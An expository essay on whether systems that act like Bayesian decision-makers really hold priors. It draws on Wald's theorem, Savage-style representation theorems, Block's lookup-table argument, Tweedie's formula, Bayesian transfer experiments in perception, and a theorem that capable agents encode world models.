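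If the costs and the reliability of the signal are fixed, the theorem rules out opposing the signal, because no prior makes that the best choice. But a device should oppose the signal if it gains from wrong guesses, or if it was built on the assumption that the signal is usually wrong. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that every option maximises expected utility for some pair of probabilities and utilities. An observer who may choose both can therefore redescribe foolish behaviour as Bayesian just as easily as sensible behaviour.

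### Infinitely many states

The theorem is exact only when there are finitely many states, whereas a coin's bias can take any value between 0 and 1. A machine could estimate the bias by reporting the observed frequency, so that seven heads in ten tosses give 0.7. This rule is admissible under squared error. After ten tails, however, it reports exactly 0, and a posterior has a mean of 0 only if it assigns probability 1 to the coin never landing heads. The rule is therefore exactly Bayes only for priors that allow just two kinds of coin, two-headed and two-tailed. An observer with such a prior would consider seven heads in ten tosses impossible, so her prior places no constraint on the machine's estimate in that case.

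It is more natural to describe the rule as a limit. A Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives an estimate of 7.01/10.02, or 0.6996, and moving both parameters closer to zero brings the estimate as close to 0.7 as one likes. Rougier calls the extensions of the theorem to infinite settings "highly technical", and many of them need limits of this kind.

Some respectable rules also fall outside the class. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate an unknown quantity, chooses the value that makes the data most probable. Charles Stein discovered that when one estimates three or more averages at once from bell-curve measurements, another rule has a lower expected total squared error than maximum likelihood, whatever the true averages are. Rougier notes that maximum likelihood is still the dominant method in applied statistics. He also defends people who keep using an inadmissible rule, since they may know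 that a better one exists without knowing what it is.

### From choices to beliefs

Decision theorists also work backwards, from a person's preferences to probabilities, and their method appears to give a more definite answer than the range from 0.2 to 0.8 that fits the wire. Savage's 1954 axioms concern preferences between options. One axiom, for example, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability function, paired with a utility function that is unique up to a choice of scale, gives expected utilities that rank the options in the same order. Philosophers call this a *representation theorem*.

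The uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.2 that the switch is at 1, and all gains and losses count four times as much for her in that setting. She has the same preferences between bets as someone with a credence of 0.5 for whom the setting makes no difference. A standard theorem assigns both a credence of 0.5. Meacham and Weisberg note that such theorems cannot correctly represent people whose utilities depend on the state, and that actual people are arguably like this.

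Lyle Zynda raised a different problem in 2000. We can keep a person's preferences fixed and represent her beliefs with numbers that aren't probabilities. Suppose we measure belief on a scale from 1 to 10, where a probability of p corresponds to 1 + 9p. For a fair coin, heads and tails each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, although certainty is only 10. These numbers break the laws of probability, but if she subtracts 1 from each and divides by 9 before weighing the outcomes, her choices do not change. According to *Realism and representations in decision theory*, which builds on Zynda's example, realists need to settle whether such alternatives describe different minds or are only different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The 1-to-10 scale looks like a different notation, since each number translates into a probability and back. The credences of 0.2 and 0.5 are harder to dismiss that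 way, because they are different opinions about the switch.

Even with one agreed notation, an agent can fit a description without having the beliefs it attributes. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and thinks one plan would do so, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, but they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

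Meacham and Weisberg expect the reply that Holmes is impossible, because a credence that has no influence on someone's choices isn't a credence. They answer that this adds a claim about how beliefs are connected to choices, which the theorem does not contain and which needs its own defence. One candidate is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, but the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. One could say that they enjoy a good bargain, but Meacham and Weisberg object that utility then becomes whatever is left of a preference once belief has been taken out, and maximising it becomes trivial. Another candidate defines "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem assigns, but they reply that the term then no longer refers to belief in the ordinary sense. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without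 Representation Theorems*, likewise sees nothing in the theorems to show that the constructed probabilities match anyone's degrees of belief.

The evidence about groceries applies only to people, so it would not count against a device that satisfied every axiom. For such a device, the dispute comes down to the question about Holmes, which is whether a credence can vary independently of the choices it is supposed to explain.

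### The lectern

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) is far more willing than Meacham and Weisberg to attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent is a believer in the fullest sense. He acknowledges the difficulty that even the lectern in his lecture room could be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

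Dennett rules out the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the same method often gives predictions that we could not practically get in any other way.

The wire that copies the signal is like the lectern. Anyone who knows that it copies can predict all its guesses, so giving it a prior of 0.3 adds nothing, and 0.7 would have done just as well. Dennett's test rules out this redescription but not Bayesian descriptions in general. The test is whether someone could have used the prior to predict a guess before seeing it.

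### Are free priors a problem?

Psychologists have had much the same argument about their own models. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained in 2012 that there are "too many arbitrary ways that priors, likelihoods, utility functions, etc., can be altered" after the results are known. They concluded that Bayesian models can account for almost any pattern of results and amount to "just-so stories". Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) report the dispute in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science* and give an example in which the fitting is visible.

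Peter Wason devised a puzzle in the 1960s in which four cards show E, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must say which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Only the E and the 7 could reveal an exception, but most people choose the E and the 2. Wason took this as a sign of biased reasoning. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed instead that people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger deck and choose the cards that would reduce their uncertainty most. Their proposal reproduces the order of people's choices, from most to least common (E, 2, 7, K), provided that vowels and even numbers are rare, with typical figures of 22 per cent for vowels and 27 per cent for even numbers.

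Rarity makes turning over the 2 very informative. If the rule holds, 81 per cent of the cards with an even number (22 out of 27) also have a vowel, compared with only 22 per cent if letters and numbers are unrelated. Turning over the 7 is less informative, because it reveals a vowel 22 per cent of the time if letters and numbers are unrelated and never if the rule holds.

But now suppose that 60 per cent of the cards have vowels and 80 per cent have even numbers. If the two possibilities start out equally probable, the order of usefulness becomes 7, E, K, 2. If people had mostly chosen the 7 and ignored the 2, these frequencies would have made them Bayesian too. This supports Bowers and Davis. However, whatever the two frequencies are, turning over the K never gives more information than turning over the 7, because the K's result is statistically a noisier copy of the 7's. If most people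 had preferred the K to the 7, no choice of frequencies would have made the model fit their choices.

Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that Bayesian models are as falsifiable as any other empirical hypothesis, since researchers can save any hypothesis by adjusting other parts of the theory. They argued that having too many adjustable parameters is a danger in all computational modelling, and that the remedy is to compare and test models carefully. They also described the Bayesian framework as a way to generate hypotheses without assuming that people are optimal.

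The reply is a fair defence of individual testable models, but Bowers and Davis were objecting to what modellers often do. Crupi and Calzavarini accept that Bayesians are not the only ones who adjust models to known results. They object when a modeller fits a Bayesian account to results that a rival account already explains, treats the two as equally well supported, and then prefers the Bayesian account because it makes people look rational. They argue that fitting a result afterwards gives much weaker support than predicting it, so the two accounts may not have been equally well supported, and that how people ought to reason is not evidence of how they do.

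They also describe a Bayesian account whose predictions could have failed. In a well-known experiment, people read that Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge it more probable that she works in a bank and campaigns as a feminist than that she works in a bank, which violates the laws of probability. Crupi and his collaborators proposed that people are responding to how strongly the description supports each statement, as Bayesian theory measures support. This account predicts that adding "owns a pair of black shoes" will mislead fewer people than adding "feminist", even though they consider the shoes more probable. Crupi and Calzavarini count this among the account's successful predictions. But the account uses Bayesian mathematics to describe judgements that violate the laws of probability, so its success is not evidence that people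 are rational.

### One prior for many problems

Wald's theorem covers one decision problem at a time and permits a different prior for each. Requiring the same prior for every problem makes it much harder to redescribe a system as Bayesian.

Suppose the device with the hidden switch now receives signals of varying reliability, along with the reliability of each one. It follows signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, but when a signal is right 70 per cent of the time, it ignores the signal and guesses 0. Each habit by itself is consistent with Bayesian updating. Following the 60 per cent signals fits any prior p between 0.4 and 0.6, and ignoring the 70 per cent signals fits any p up to 0.3, so no single prior fits both.

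If the two kinds of signal are equally common and we treat the whole arrangement as one problem, the device's risk is 0.2 when the switch is at 0 and 0.7 when it is at 1. A device that did the opposite, following the stronger signal and guessing 0 on the weaker one, would have risks of 0.15 and 0.65. Both are lower, so the original device's behaviour is inadmissible. Wald's theorem rules out more kinds of behaviour as more problems are pooled.

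A consistent device also reveals more about its implied prior. If it follows every signal that is at least 65 per cent reliable and guesses 0 whenever the reliability is 60 per cent or less, and both kinds of error are equally bad, then p must lie between 0.35 and 0.4. Testing reliability in finer steps would narrow the range further. The same demand for consistency could test Bayesian explanations of the card puzzle. An experimenter could show people a deck in which vowels and even numbers are common and see whether they switch to the 7.

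Dennett uses a thermostat to make the same point about beliefs in general. A simple thermostat has so few states that it could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well, so little justifies saying that its states are about heat. He then imagines adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer consistent ways to interpret the states. He thinks that enough additions leave only one interpretation in practice, though never in principle.

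He needs the qualification because prior and cost can trade off against each other. Varying the reliability of the signals and the announced costs of errors fixes only the product of the prior odds and any extra weight that the device attaches to setting 1. A prior of 0.5 with no extra weight and a prior of 0.2 with a weight of 4 therefore lead to the same guesses. An experimenter can separate them with a simple test of Bayesian transfer, in which she controls the switch herself and sets it to 1 in exactly half of the trials. If the device takes the new frequency into account and keeps its old weights, a device with a weight of 4 will guess 1 against any signal for 0 that is less than 80 per cent reliable. A device with no extra weight will follow every signal that is better than chance.

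## Could a lookup table or a learned habit do the same?

Wald's theorem covers every decision procedure, including one printed in a table, like the table machine's. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that no pattern of behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. His argument also applies to inference.

### Block's conversation machine

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a large and patient team could, in principle, list every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Block suggests that the team write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine holds the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the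 conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that start with those three lines. It repeats this search after each new sentence from the judge.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but the team thought of every joke it makes, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of how well he plays chess.

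Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He thinks Martians who behaved like us but thought by quite different methods could still be intelligent, because he excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as the tape search. He says his machine lacks "richness" but admits he can't say what that consists of.

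The same verdict seems right for the table machine. Somebody worked out 9/13 before printing it, and looking it up is not an inference, just as looking up a logarithm is not a calculation. But the person who fills in the table need not use Bayes' rule either. Suppose an apprentice at the coin factory, which makes coins of every bias equally often, tosses a huge number of coins. For every possible record of tosses, she notes how often the next toss landed heads and writes that fraction in the record's row. For any record with seven heads in ten tosses, the fraction will approach 2/3. Block's complaint that the programmers did the thinking doesn't apply here, since nobody weighed any hypotheses. The table still gives the Bayesian answers, because the factory's coins have the distribution of biases that the prior describes.

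### Counting the rows

The apprentice's method needs a lot of rows. There is one possible record with no tosses, two with one toss, four with two tosses, and so on, which makes 2²¹ − 1, or 2,097,151, records of up to 20 tosses. For up to 100 tosses the total is about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The method also needs a lot of coins to fill those rows, because any particular sequence of 20 tosses with ten heads turns up about once in 3.9 million coins.

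If the apprentice notices that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, she can merge all the records with the same number of heads and tosses. There are n+1 possible numbers of heads in n tosses, so she needs 231 pairs of counts for up to 20 tosses and 5,151 for up to 100. On average, one coin in 21 gives ten heads in twenty tosses, in any order.

If a system predicts correctly after records it cannot have seen before, and has too little memory to hold a row for each, it isn't using the full table. For example, the secret-code task of Agarwal and colleagues has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many for a network to have memorised. But this argument rules out only the full table. A system could still use a much smaller one, such as a table with 231 rows. The counting and correcting machines need even less memory, and a system that only has to be roughly right can save memory in other ways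 too.

Block considers a similar objection to his own machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, the machine would have to record 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. But for someone who wants to know how an actual brain or program works, the size of the table is good evidence against a lookup table.

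Block also points out that the list can be shortened without making the machine any cleverer. A tree that stores shared openings only once avoids most of the duplication, and a vocabulary of 850 words would be enough for ordinary conversation. The machine could also use stock tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". Some researchers in artificial intelligence would therefore add a condition to the definition that the system must avoid an exponential growth of search. Block answers that if postponing this growth for long enough counts as avoiding it, some version of his machine may meet the condition, and if it doesn't count, people may fail to meet it. He adds that anyone who adds this condition has already accepted that the processing matters.

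### A single learned weight

Some shortcuts to Bayesian answers are far smaller than a lookup table and contain no prior. Suppose a target's position θ on a line follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 3, and an observer receives a signal x, which is θ plus bell-curve noise with variance 1. Under a squared-error penalty, the best guess is the posterior mean, which here is the signal multiplied by 3/(3+1), or 0.75x.

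A learner could multiply every signal by some number w, see the true position afterwards, and adjust w a little to reduce the error. The average squared error is 3(1−w)² + w², which is smallest when w is 0.75, so w settles close to that value. The learner then makes nearly the same guesses as the Bayesian observer while storing only one number. Nobody could work out the prior from that number, since a prior variance of 6 and a noise variance of 2 would also lead to 0.75.

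### Tweedie's formula

The learner with the adjustable weight needs to see the true positions. When the noise follows a bell curve of known variance σ², Tweedie's formula removes that need. It is named after Maurice Tweedie, whom Herbert Robbins credited with it in 1956.

Let f(x) be the density of the signals, which describes how often signals near x occur over all the trials. Let φ be the bell curve of the noise and π the prior over positions. A signal at x can come from any position, so

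f(x) = ∫ φ(x−θ) π(θ) dθ.

Differentiating φ(x−θ) with respect to x multiplies it by (θ−x)/σ². The slope of f is therefore

f′(x) = ∫ ((θ−x)/σ²) φ(x−θ) π(θ) dθ.

By Bayes' rule, φ(x−θ)π(θ)/f(x) is the posterior density of θ after the signal x. Dividing both sides by f(x) turns the right-hand side into an average over the posterior:

f′(x)/f(x) = (E[θ|x] − x)/σ²,

where E[θ|x] is the posterior mean. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

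E[θ|x] = x + σ² f′(x)/f(x).

The prior no longer appears in the formula. With the prior variance of 3 and the noise variance of 1, the signals follow a bell curve with variance 4, so f(x) is proportional to exp(−x²/8) and f′(x)/f(x) is −x/4. The formula then gives a posterior mean of x − x/4, or 0.75x, as before.

The correction works because the sign of f′ shows which side of x has more signals. If signals are more common to the left, noise is more likely to have pushed this signal to the right than to the left, so the best guess lies a little to the left of it. A device could keep a histogram of its past signals, estimate the slope at the latest one and apply the formula, without being given any target's true position.

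Martin Raphan and Eero Simoncelli (2011), in *Least Squares Estimation Without Priors or Supervision*, derive similar formulas for many other kinds of noise. For example, if a detector counts flashes from a source of unknown brightness and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the posterior mean after x flashes is (x+1)f(x+1)/f(x), where f(x) is the share of all trials with x flashes. They also extend Charles Stein's method for choosing the best rule from a family using only noisy signals. For the rule wx, the average squared error equals 4(1−w)² + 2w − 1, where 4 is the variance of the signals and the other terms come from the known noise. This error is smallest at w = 0.75, which a device can find without seeing a true position.

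One could fairly object that a histogram of signals is a kind of prior, since the density f is the prior π blurred by the noise, and in theory one can undo the blurring and recover π exactly. The device never does this, though, and with a finite number of signals the result would be unreliable, because small errors in f become large errors in π.

### Learning from rewards

In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns from reward alone. It keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation and comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates, without any description of how the signals arise. Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, showed that such a program learns to weight two uncertain cues by their reliability, as Ernst and Banks's subjects did with sight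 and touch, and that it still works when the reliabilities change.

They also tested a harder problem, in which the two cues may come from one object or from two, and the program should combine them only if they come from the same object. The trained program behaved most like Bayesian model averaging, which here means weighting the estimate for each case by that case's probability. *Reward Maximization Justifies the Transition from Sensory Selection at Childhood* (Daee, Mirian and Ahmadabadi, 2014) uses reward learning to explain why children mostly rely on a single sense while adults combine several. Its learner makes no prior assumptions about how the senses work. It learns about each sense separately and about the senses jointly, in parallel, and uses a simple statistical test to decide which source to trust.

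These simulations show that near-optimal weighting is weak evidence for an internal prior and likelihood, since learning from rewards can produce it too, but they don't establish that people learn this way. Biologists have met the same problem in animals. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, recall a 1981 paper by Anthony Janetos and Blaine Cole about two tasks in which animals came close to an optimal strategy, but a very simple rule would have done about as well.

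### The transfer test

In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) accept that performance must be near-optimal to support the claim that perception is Bayesian inference, but they call this a weak criterion. They describe a process that combines cues almost optimally but hardly resembles Bayesian calculation. According to Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, this process learns from rewards and builds a separate look-up table for each pairing of a prior with a likelihood.

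Maloney and Mamassian therefore propose a test of *Bayesian transfer*. The experimenter trains a system on some combinations of prior, likelihood and loss until it does well. She then replaces one component with another that the system already knows or can judge, and tests the system before it can learn from feedback. A system that stores the components separately can recombine them and do well immediately, while one that has learned a response to each combination has to learn new responses.

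Suppose the targets come from either a wide prior with variance 3 or a narrow prior with variance 1, and the noise variance also changes. The correct weight on the signal is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances.

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 | Noise variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide prior | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Narrow prior | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

An experimenter could train a learner on the wide prior with noise of 1 and 3, and on the narrow prior with noise of 1 only, then test it on the narrow prior with noise of 3. A Bayesian would immediately use a weight of 0.25. A learner with a separate habit for each combination would have none for this one, and if it borrowed the habit from a combination with the same prior or the same noise, it would use 0.5.

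Storing components also takes much less memory. Ten priors, ten noise levels and ten reward schemes make 1,000 combinations. A table needs a row for each, while a system that stores the components separately needs only 30 items and a way to combine them.

### How people do

The clearest evidence against a lookup table or a learned habit comes from experiments that change the loss. In one that Maloney and Zhang review, Julia Trommershäuser and colleagues gave people 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle on a screen. People can't control such fast movements exactly, so their touches scattered around the point they aimed at. After several hundred practice trials, the experimenters introduced a penalty for touching a red circle that partly overlapped the green one. This moved the best place to aim away from the red circle, by a distance that depended on how much each person's touches scattered.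 People aimed close to that place in all six arrangements of the circles, and their aim showed no visible trend over the first few trials with the penalty.

In a similar experiment on the timing of movements, Todd Hudson, Maloney and Landy checked whether trial and error could explain the result. They simulated a learner that shifted its timing away from the penalty after each penalty and towards the target after each miss. Its average times ended up about right, but each reach depended on the one before, and its timing was more variable than during practice in 17 cases out of 20. People's reaches showed neither pattern. However, when Shih-Wei Wu and colleagues used two penalty regions of different severity, people made systematic errors in where they aimed.

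The results are more mixed when people have to learn the prior during the experiment. Kiryakova and colleagues report that Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Kording found transfer in 2014. Participants learned one prior with two levels of noise, then a second prior with only one of those levels. When the other level returned, without feedback, they immediately weighted it differently than they had under the first prior.

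Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder. Their 26 participants looked for a hidden octopus, guided by eight dots. The locations of black and white octopuses came from different priors, one narrow and one wide. After three blocks of 300 trials, the researchers added a more scattered set of dots. People should have relied on it less than on the moderately scattered dots, but they did not do so significantly. In a second experiment, people were told that the two priors differed in spread, and they relied on the new dots less, though still far too much. In a third experiment, people saw all three levels of scatter from the beginning and still gave the dots too much weight, so a failure to transfer cannot be the whole explanation.

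In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) tried to separate poor transfer from poor estimates. They inferred from each person's behaviour in training how uncertain that person took the prior and the dots to be, and used this to predict how far the weight should change in a new combination. Their transfer score is the actual change divided by the predicted one, so 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. People averaged 0.59 when they learned two priors one after the other and 0.46 when they learned both at once, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores are clearly between 0 and 1. In another experiment, people coped better with a new level of scatter between two familiar ones than with one outside the familiar range.

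### Which mimics could pass?

A system that passes the test must have kept something about the prior that it can use with a new likelihood or loss, so it is not using a separate habit for each combination it has met. Lin and colleagues stress that this still doesn't identify the algorithm the system uses.

The experimenter's choice of combination also matters. In the example of the two priors, a learner might notice that changing the noise from 1 to 3 lowers the weight by 0.25, and that changing from the wide prior to the narrow one does too. If it subtracts both from 0.75, it gets 0.25, which is exactly right, although it doesn't know why the method works. If it has also learned the weight for the wide prior with noise of 9 and applies the same method to the narrow prior, it gets 0, whereas the right weight is 0.1. Such a learner would do best on new conditions close to the ones it has trained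 on, much like Lin and colleagues' participants.

A device that uses Tweedie's formula would also pass some tests. Suppose its noise variance rises from 1 to 2, so that the right answer is 0.6x. The device could blur its old histogram with extra noise of variance 1, which raises the variance of the signals to 5, and the formula would then give x − 2x/5, or 0.6x. If it updated the noise variance in the formula but didn't blur the histogram, it would get 0.5x. Blurring by the right amount would work immediately for any noisier signal. A clearer signal is harder to handle because the device would have to sharpen the histogram, which amounts to reconstructing the prior.

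A big enough lookup table can also pass the test if whoever filled it in foresaw the new combination. So the test is only as good as the experimenter's reasons for thinking the system has never met that combination. For example, a person may have had a lifetime of practice with dim light, even if dim light is new to the experiment.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the system may have kept its components separate but estimated one of them badly, or may not have detected the change. Even the list machine would fail if somebody swapped the coin's prior without signaling the change. Maloney and Zhang call systems that follow the Bayesian steps with inaccurate components "imperfectly optimal observers" and suggest a further check. If two experiments give different estimates of what should be the same prior, they write, "there are serious grounds to question the entire Bayesian enterprise".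 This check resembles the demand for one prior across many problems.

### Recovering a model from a policy

A system that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must behave in a way that reflects how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states. The *transition probability* P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, given a goal and what has happened so far.

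Suppose a robot can toss a coin with a bias of 0.7, meaning it lands heads with probability 0.7. The robot's goal is to get either at most r heads in 100 tosses or more than r, and it must commit to one of these at the start by pressing one of two buttons. "More than r" is likelier if r is 69 or less, and "at most r" is likelier if r is 70 or more, so a robot that always commits to the likelier alternative will switch at 70. From that switch alone, we can tell that the bias is between about 0.694 and 0.704. With ten tosses, the switch would only place it between 0.645 and 0.742.

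The general proof also uses either-or choices. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. They then show how to estimate every transition probability from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

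For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with the best possible chance of success (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent with only a tenth of that chance (δ = 0.9) has to handle goals of depth 501 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The proof requires only n suitable goals of a given depth, not all of them.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and follows a deterministic policy. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, every state can be reached from every other, and at least two actions are available. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and covers agents that master a narrower range of goals.

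The result requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach in a single step, its policy implies nothing about how large the transition probabilities are. By comparison, the wire that copied its signal at least put some limits on the prior.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's strict success condition, because at every goal depth they failed completely at some goals. The estimates of the transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

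The experimenter sets the goals, so she does not have to guess what the agent values, as she would if she worked back from its preferences using Savage's method. Richens and colleagues note that Savage's method can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the world's actual probabilities, which a successful policy must reflect, rather than the agent's beliefs about them. To recover those beliefs, they replace the assumption that the agent succeeds with the assumption that it does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, but only because they have assumed that it exists.

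The theorem also recovers much less than a posterior. It gives a single probability for each transition and doesn't indicate how sure the agent is. A robot whose credences are spread evenly on either side of 0.7 would switch at about the same value of r as one that is certain the bias is 0.7.

The theorem also doesn't show that the probability is stored anywhere. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Since the theorem concerns only the policy, it applies equally to a robot that looks up every action in a printed table. For the coin, the relevant rows would read "more than r" for every r up to 69 and "at most r" from 70 to 100. An observer could infer a bias of about 0.7 from these rows, though the number 0.7 isn't printed in any of them. Someone who replaced the coin with one whose bias was 0.6 would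 have to change ten of these rows by hand, along with every other row whose best action depended on the coin.

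## What do realists and instrumentalists about Bayesian models claim?

A robot that follows a printed table can act on the right probability without storing it. Most experiments on people record only stimuli and responses, so they leave a similar doubt about whether people store probabilities. Bayesian models describe many of these results well, including how people judge size, speed and distance, but philosophers disagree about what that success shows.

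*Realists* think a Bayesian model's success is evidence about how the mind works. In Rescorla's version, when a Bayesian model explains the data well, we have good reason to believe that the mind has priors and posteriors at least roughly like the model's, and gets from one to the other roughly as the model describes. *Instrumentalists* regard the model as a useful device for predicting outputs from inputs, and think its success gives us no reason to believe that the mind has anything like a prior or a posterior.

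A realist can reject many Bayesian models, since realism covers only those that explain well, and can accept that the mind's calculations are approximate. An instrumentalist need not deny that people have priors, and may say only that the evidence has not shown that they do.

### Touch and sight

The standard example is the 2002 experiment in which Ernst and Banks had people compare the heights of two ridges by sight, touch or both. They varied how reliable sight was by adding visual noise at four levels.

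Let v be the variance of a person's estimates from sight alone, and t the variance from touch alone. Suppose that the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, and that every height is equally probable beforehand. The posterior is then proportional to the product of two bell curves, which is another bell curve. Its mean is a weighted average of the two estimates, in which each sense counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance:

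weight on sight = (1/v) / (1/v + 1/t) = t/(v+t).

The weight on touch is v/(v+t), and the variance of the combined estimate is vt/(v+t), which is always smaller than either v or t.

Suppose the visual estimate has a variance v of 1 and the touch estimate has a variance t of 4. A ridge looks 56 mm high but feels 51 mm high. Sight gets a weight of 0.8, so the best estimate is 55 mm, with a variance of 0.8. If visual noise raises v to 16, the weight on sight falls to 0.2, and the best estimate from the same two readings is 52 mm, with a variance of 3.2.

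When Ernst and Banks put the measured v and t into the formula, the result was very close to the variance of people's judgements when they used both senses. They concluded that people combine sight and touch "in a statistically optimal fashion". The single-sense trials had already fixed the prediction, so the experimenters had little room to adjust the model afterwards.

However, the experiment is an awkward example of Bayesian inference. Zednik and Jäkel point out in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* that Ernst and Banks used neither a prior nor a cost function. They used maximum likelihood, which gives the Bayesian answer if one assumes a flat prior. The same weights can be derived without assigning probabilities to heights. If an observer puts a weight w on sight and 1−w on touch, the variance of her estimates is w²v + (1−w)²t, which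 is smallest when w is t/(v+t). A system that found these weights by any means would behave exactly like a Bayesian one.

### Two reasons to stop at prediction

Colombo and Seriès argue that results like this currently support only an instrumentalist reading. Their first reason is that the method only measures performance against a benchmark. Ernst and Banks's model does not specify how the perceptual system acquires, represents or transforms information, so the system could score well using non-Bayesian methods.

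This is a sound objection to inferring the mechanism from one experiment. It is weaker as a general rule, because a model can accurately describe things its builder never set out to describe. Someone might fit the formula (h+1)/(n+2) to the counting machine's displays just to forecast them, and the formula would also happen to describe how the machine works.

Their second reason is that modellers usually choose the prior and the loss function for mathematical convenience. Ernst and Banks's flat prior is defensible, since their subjects had no experience of the task, but perception adapts to what is common in the world, and the prior in a model of the mechanism should reflect that. Ernst and Banks also assumed that the penalty for an error grows with its square, without evidence that people penalise errors this way. In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert estimated the penalty from people's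 choices in a movement task and found that it grew roughly with the square of the error for small errors but much more slowly for large ones.

In the ridge experiment, the choice of penalty makes little difference. The posterior is a symmetrical bell curve, so the squared penalty and a gentler one both make the middle value the best estimate. The objection is stronger when the posterior is lopsided, because different penalties then lead to different best estimates.

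Colombo and Seriès say their instrumentalism rests on the current evidence. They would take a realist reading more seriously if researchers estimated a person's prior and loss function in one task and used them unchanged to predict that person's behaviour in another. This resembles the transfer test, but they warn that it may not be feasible, because a prior that people use in one experiment may be specific to it. They also want Bayesian models to yield informative predictions about the brain. Until then, they think, people behaving like Bayesian observers can motivate a search for Bayesian machinery in the brain but does not oblige anyone to believe it exists.

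Colombo and Seriès consider an old realist reply, the no-miracles argument, which they trace to Hilary Putnam. It holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. They answer that the argument is controversial, and that Bayesian models of perception are not even meant to describe mechanisms.

### Explanatory success

Rescorla makes a related argument. He holds that a theory's explanatory success is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think it approximately true. The success of modern physics gives us reason to believe in subatomic particles, and he thinks the success of some Bayesian models gives us reason to believe in credences. A few philosophers, such as Bas van Fraassen, are instrumentalists about science in general and can consistently reject both conclusions. But most instrumentalists about Bayesian models believe in subatomic particles,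 so Rescorla asks them why they treat priors differently.

One of his examples concerns *dead reckoning*, keeping track of one's position from one's own movement. People who navigate towards a target this way tend to overshoot it. In 2018 Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues explained this with a prior that favours slow speeds. A person with such a prior underestimates her speed, and therefore how far she has come, so she carries on past the target. If she judges her speed to be 0.8 of what it is, she will think she has covered 10 m when she has covered 12.5 m.

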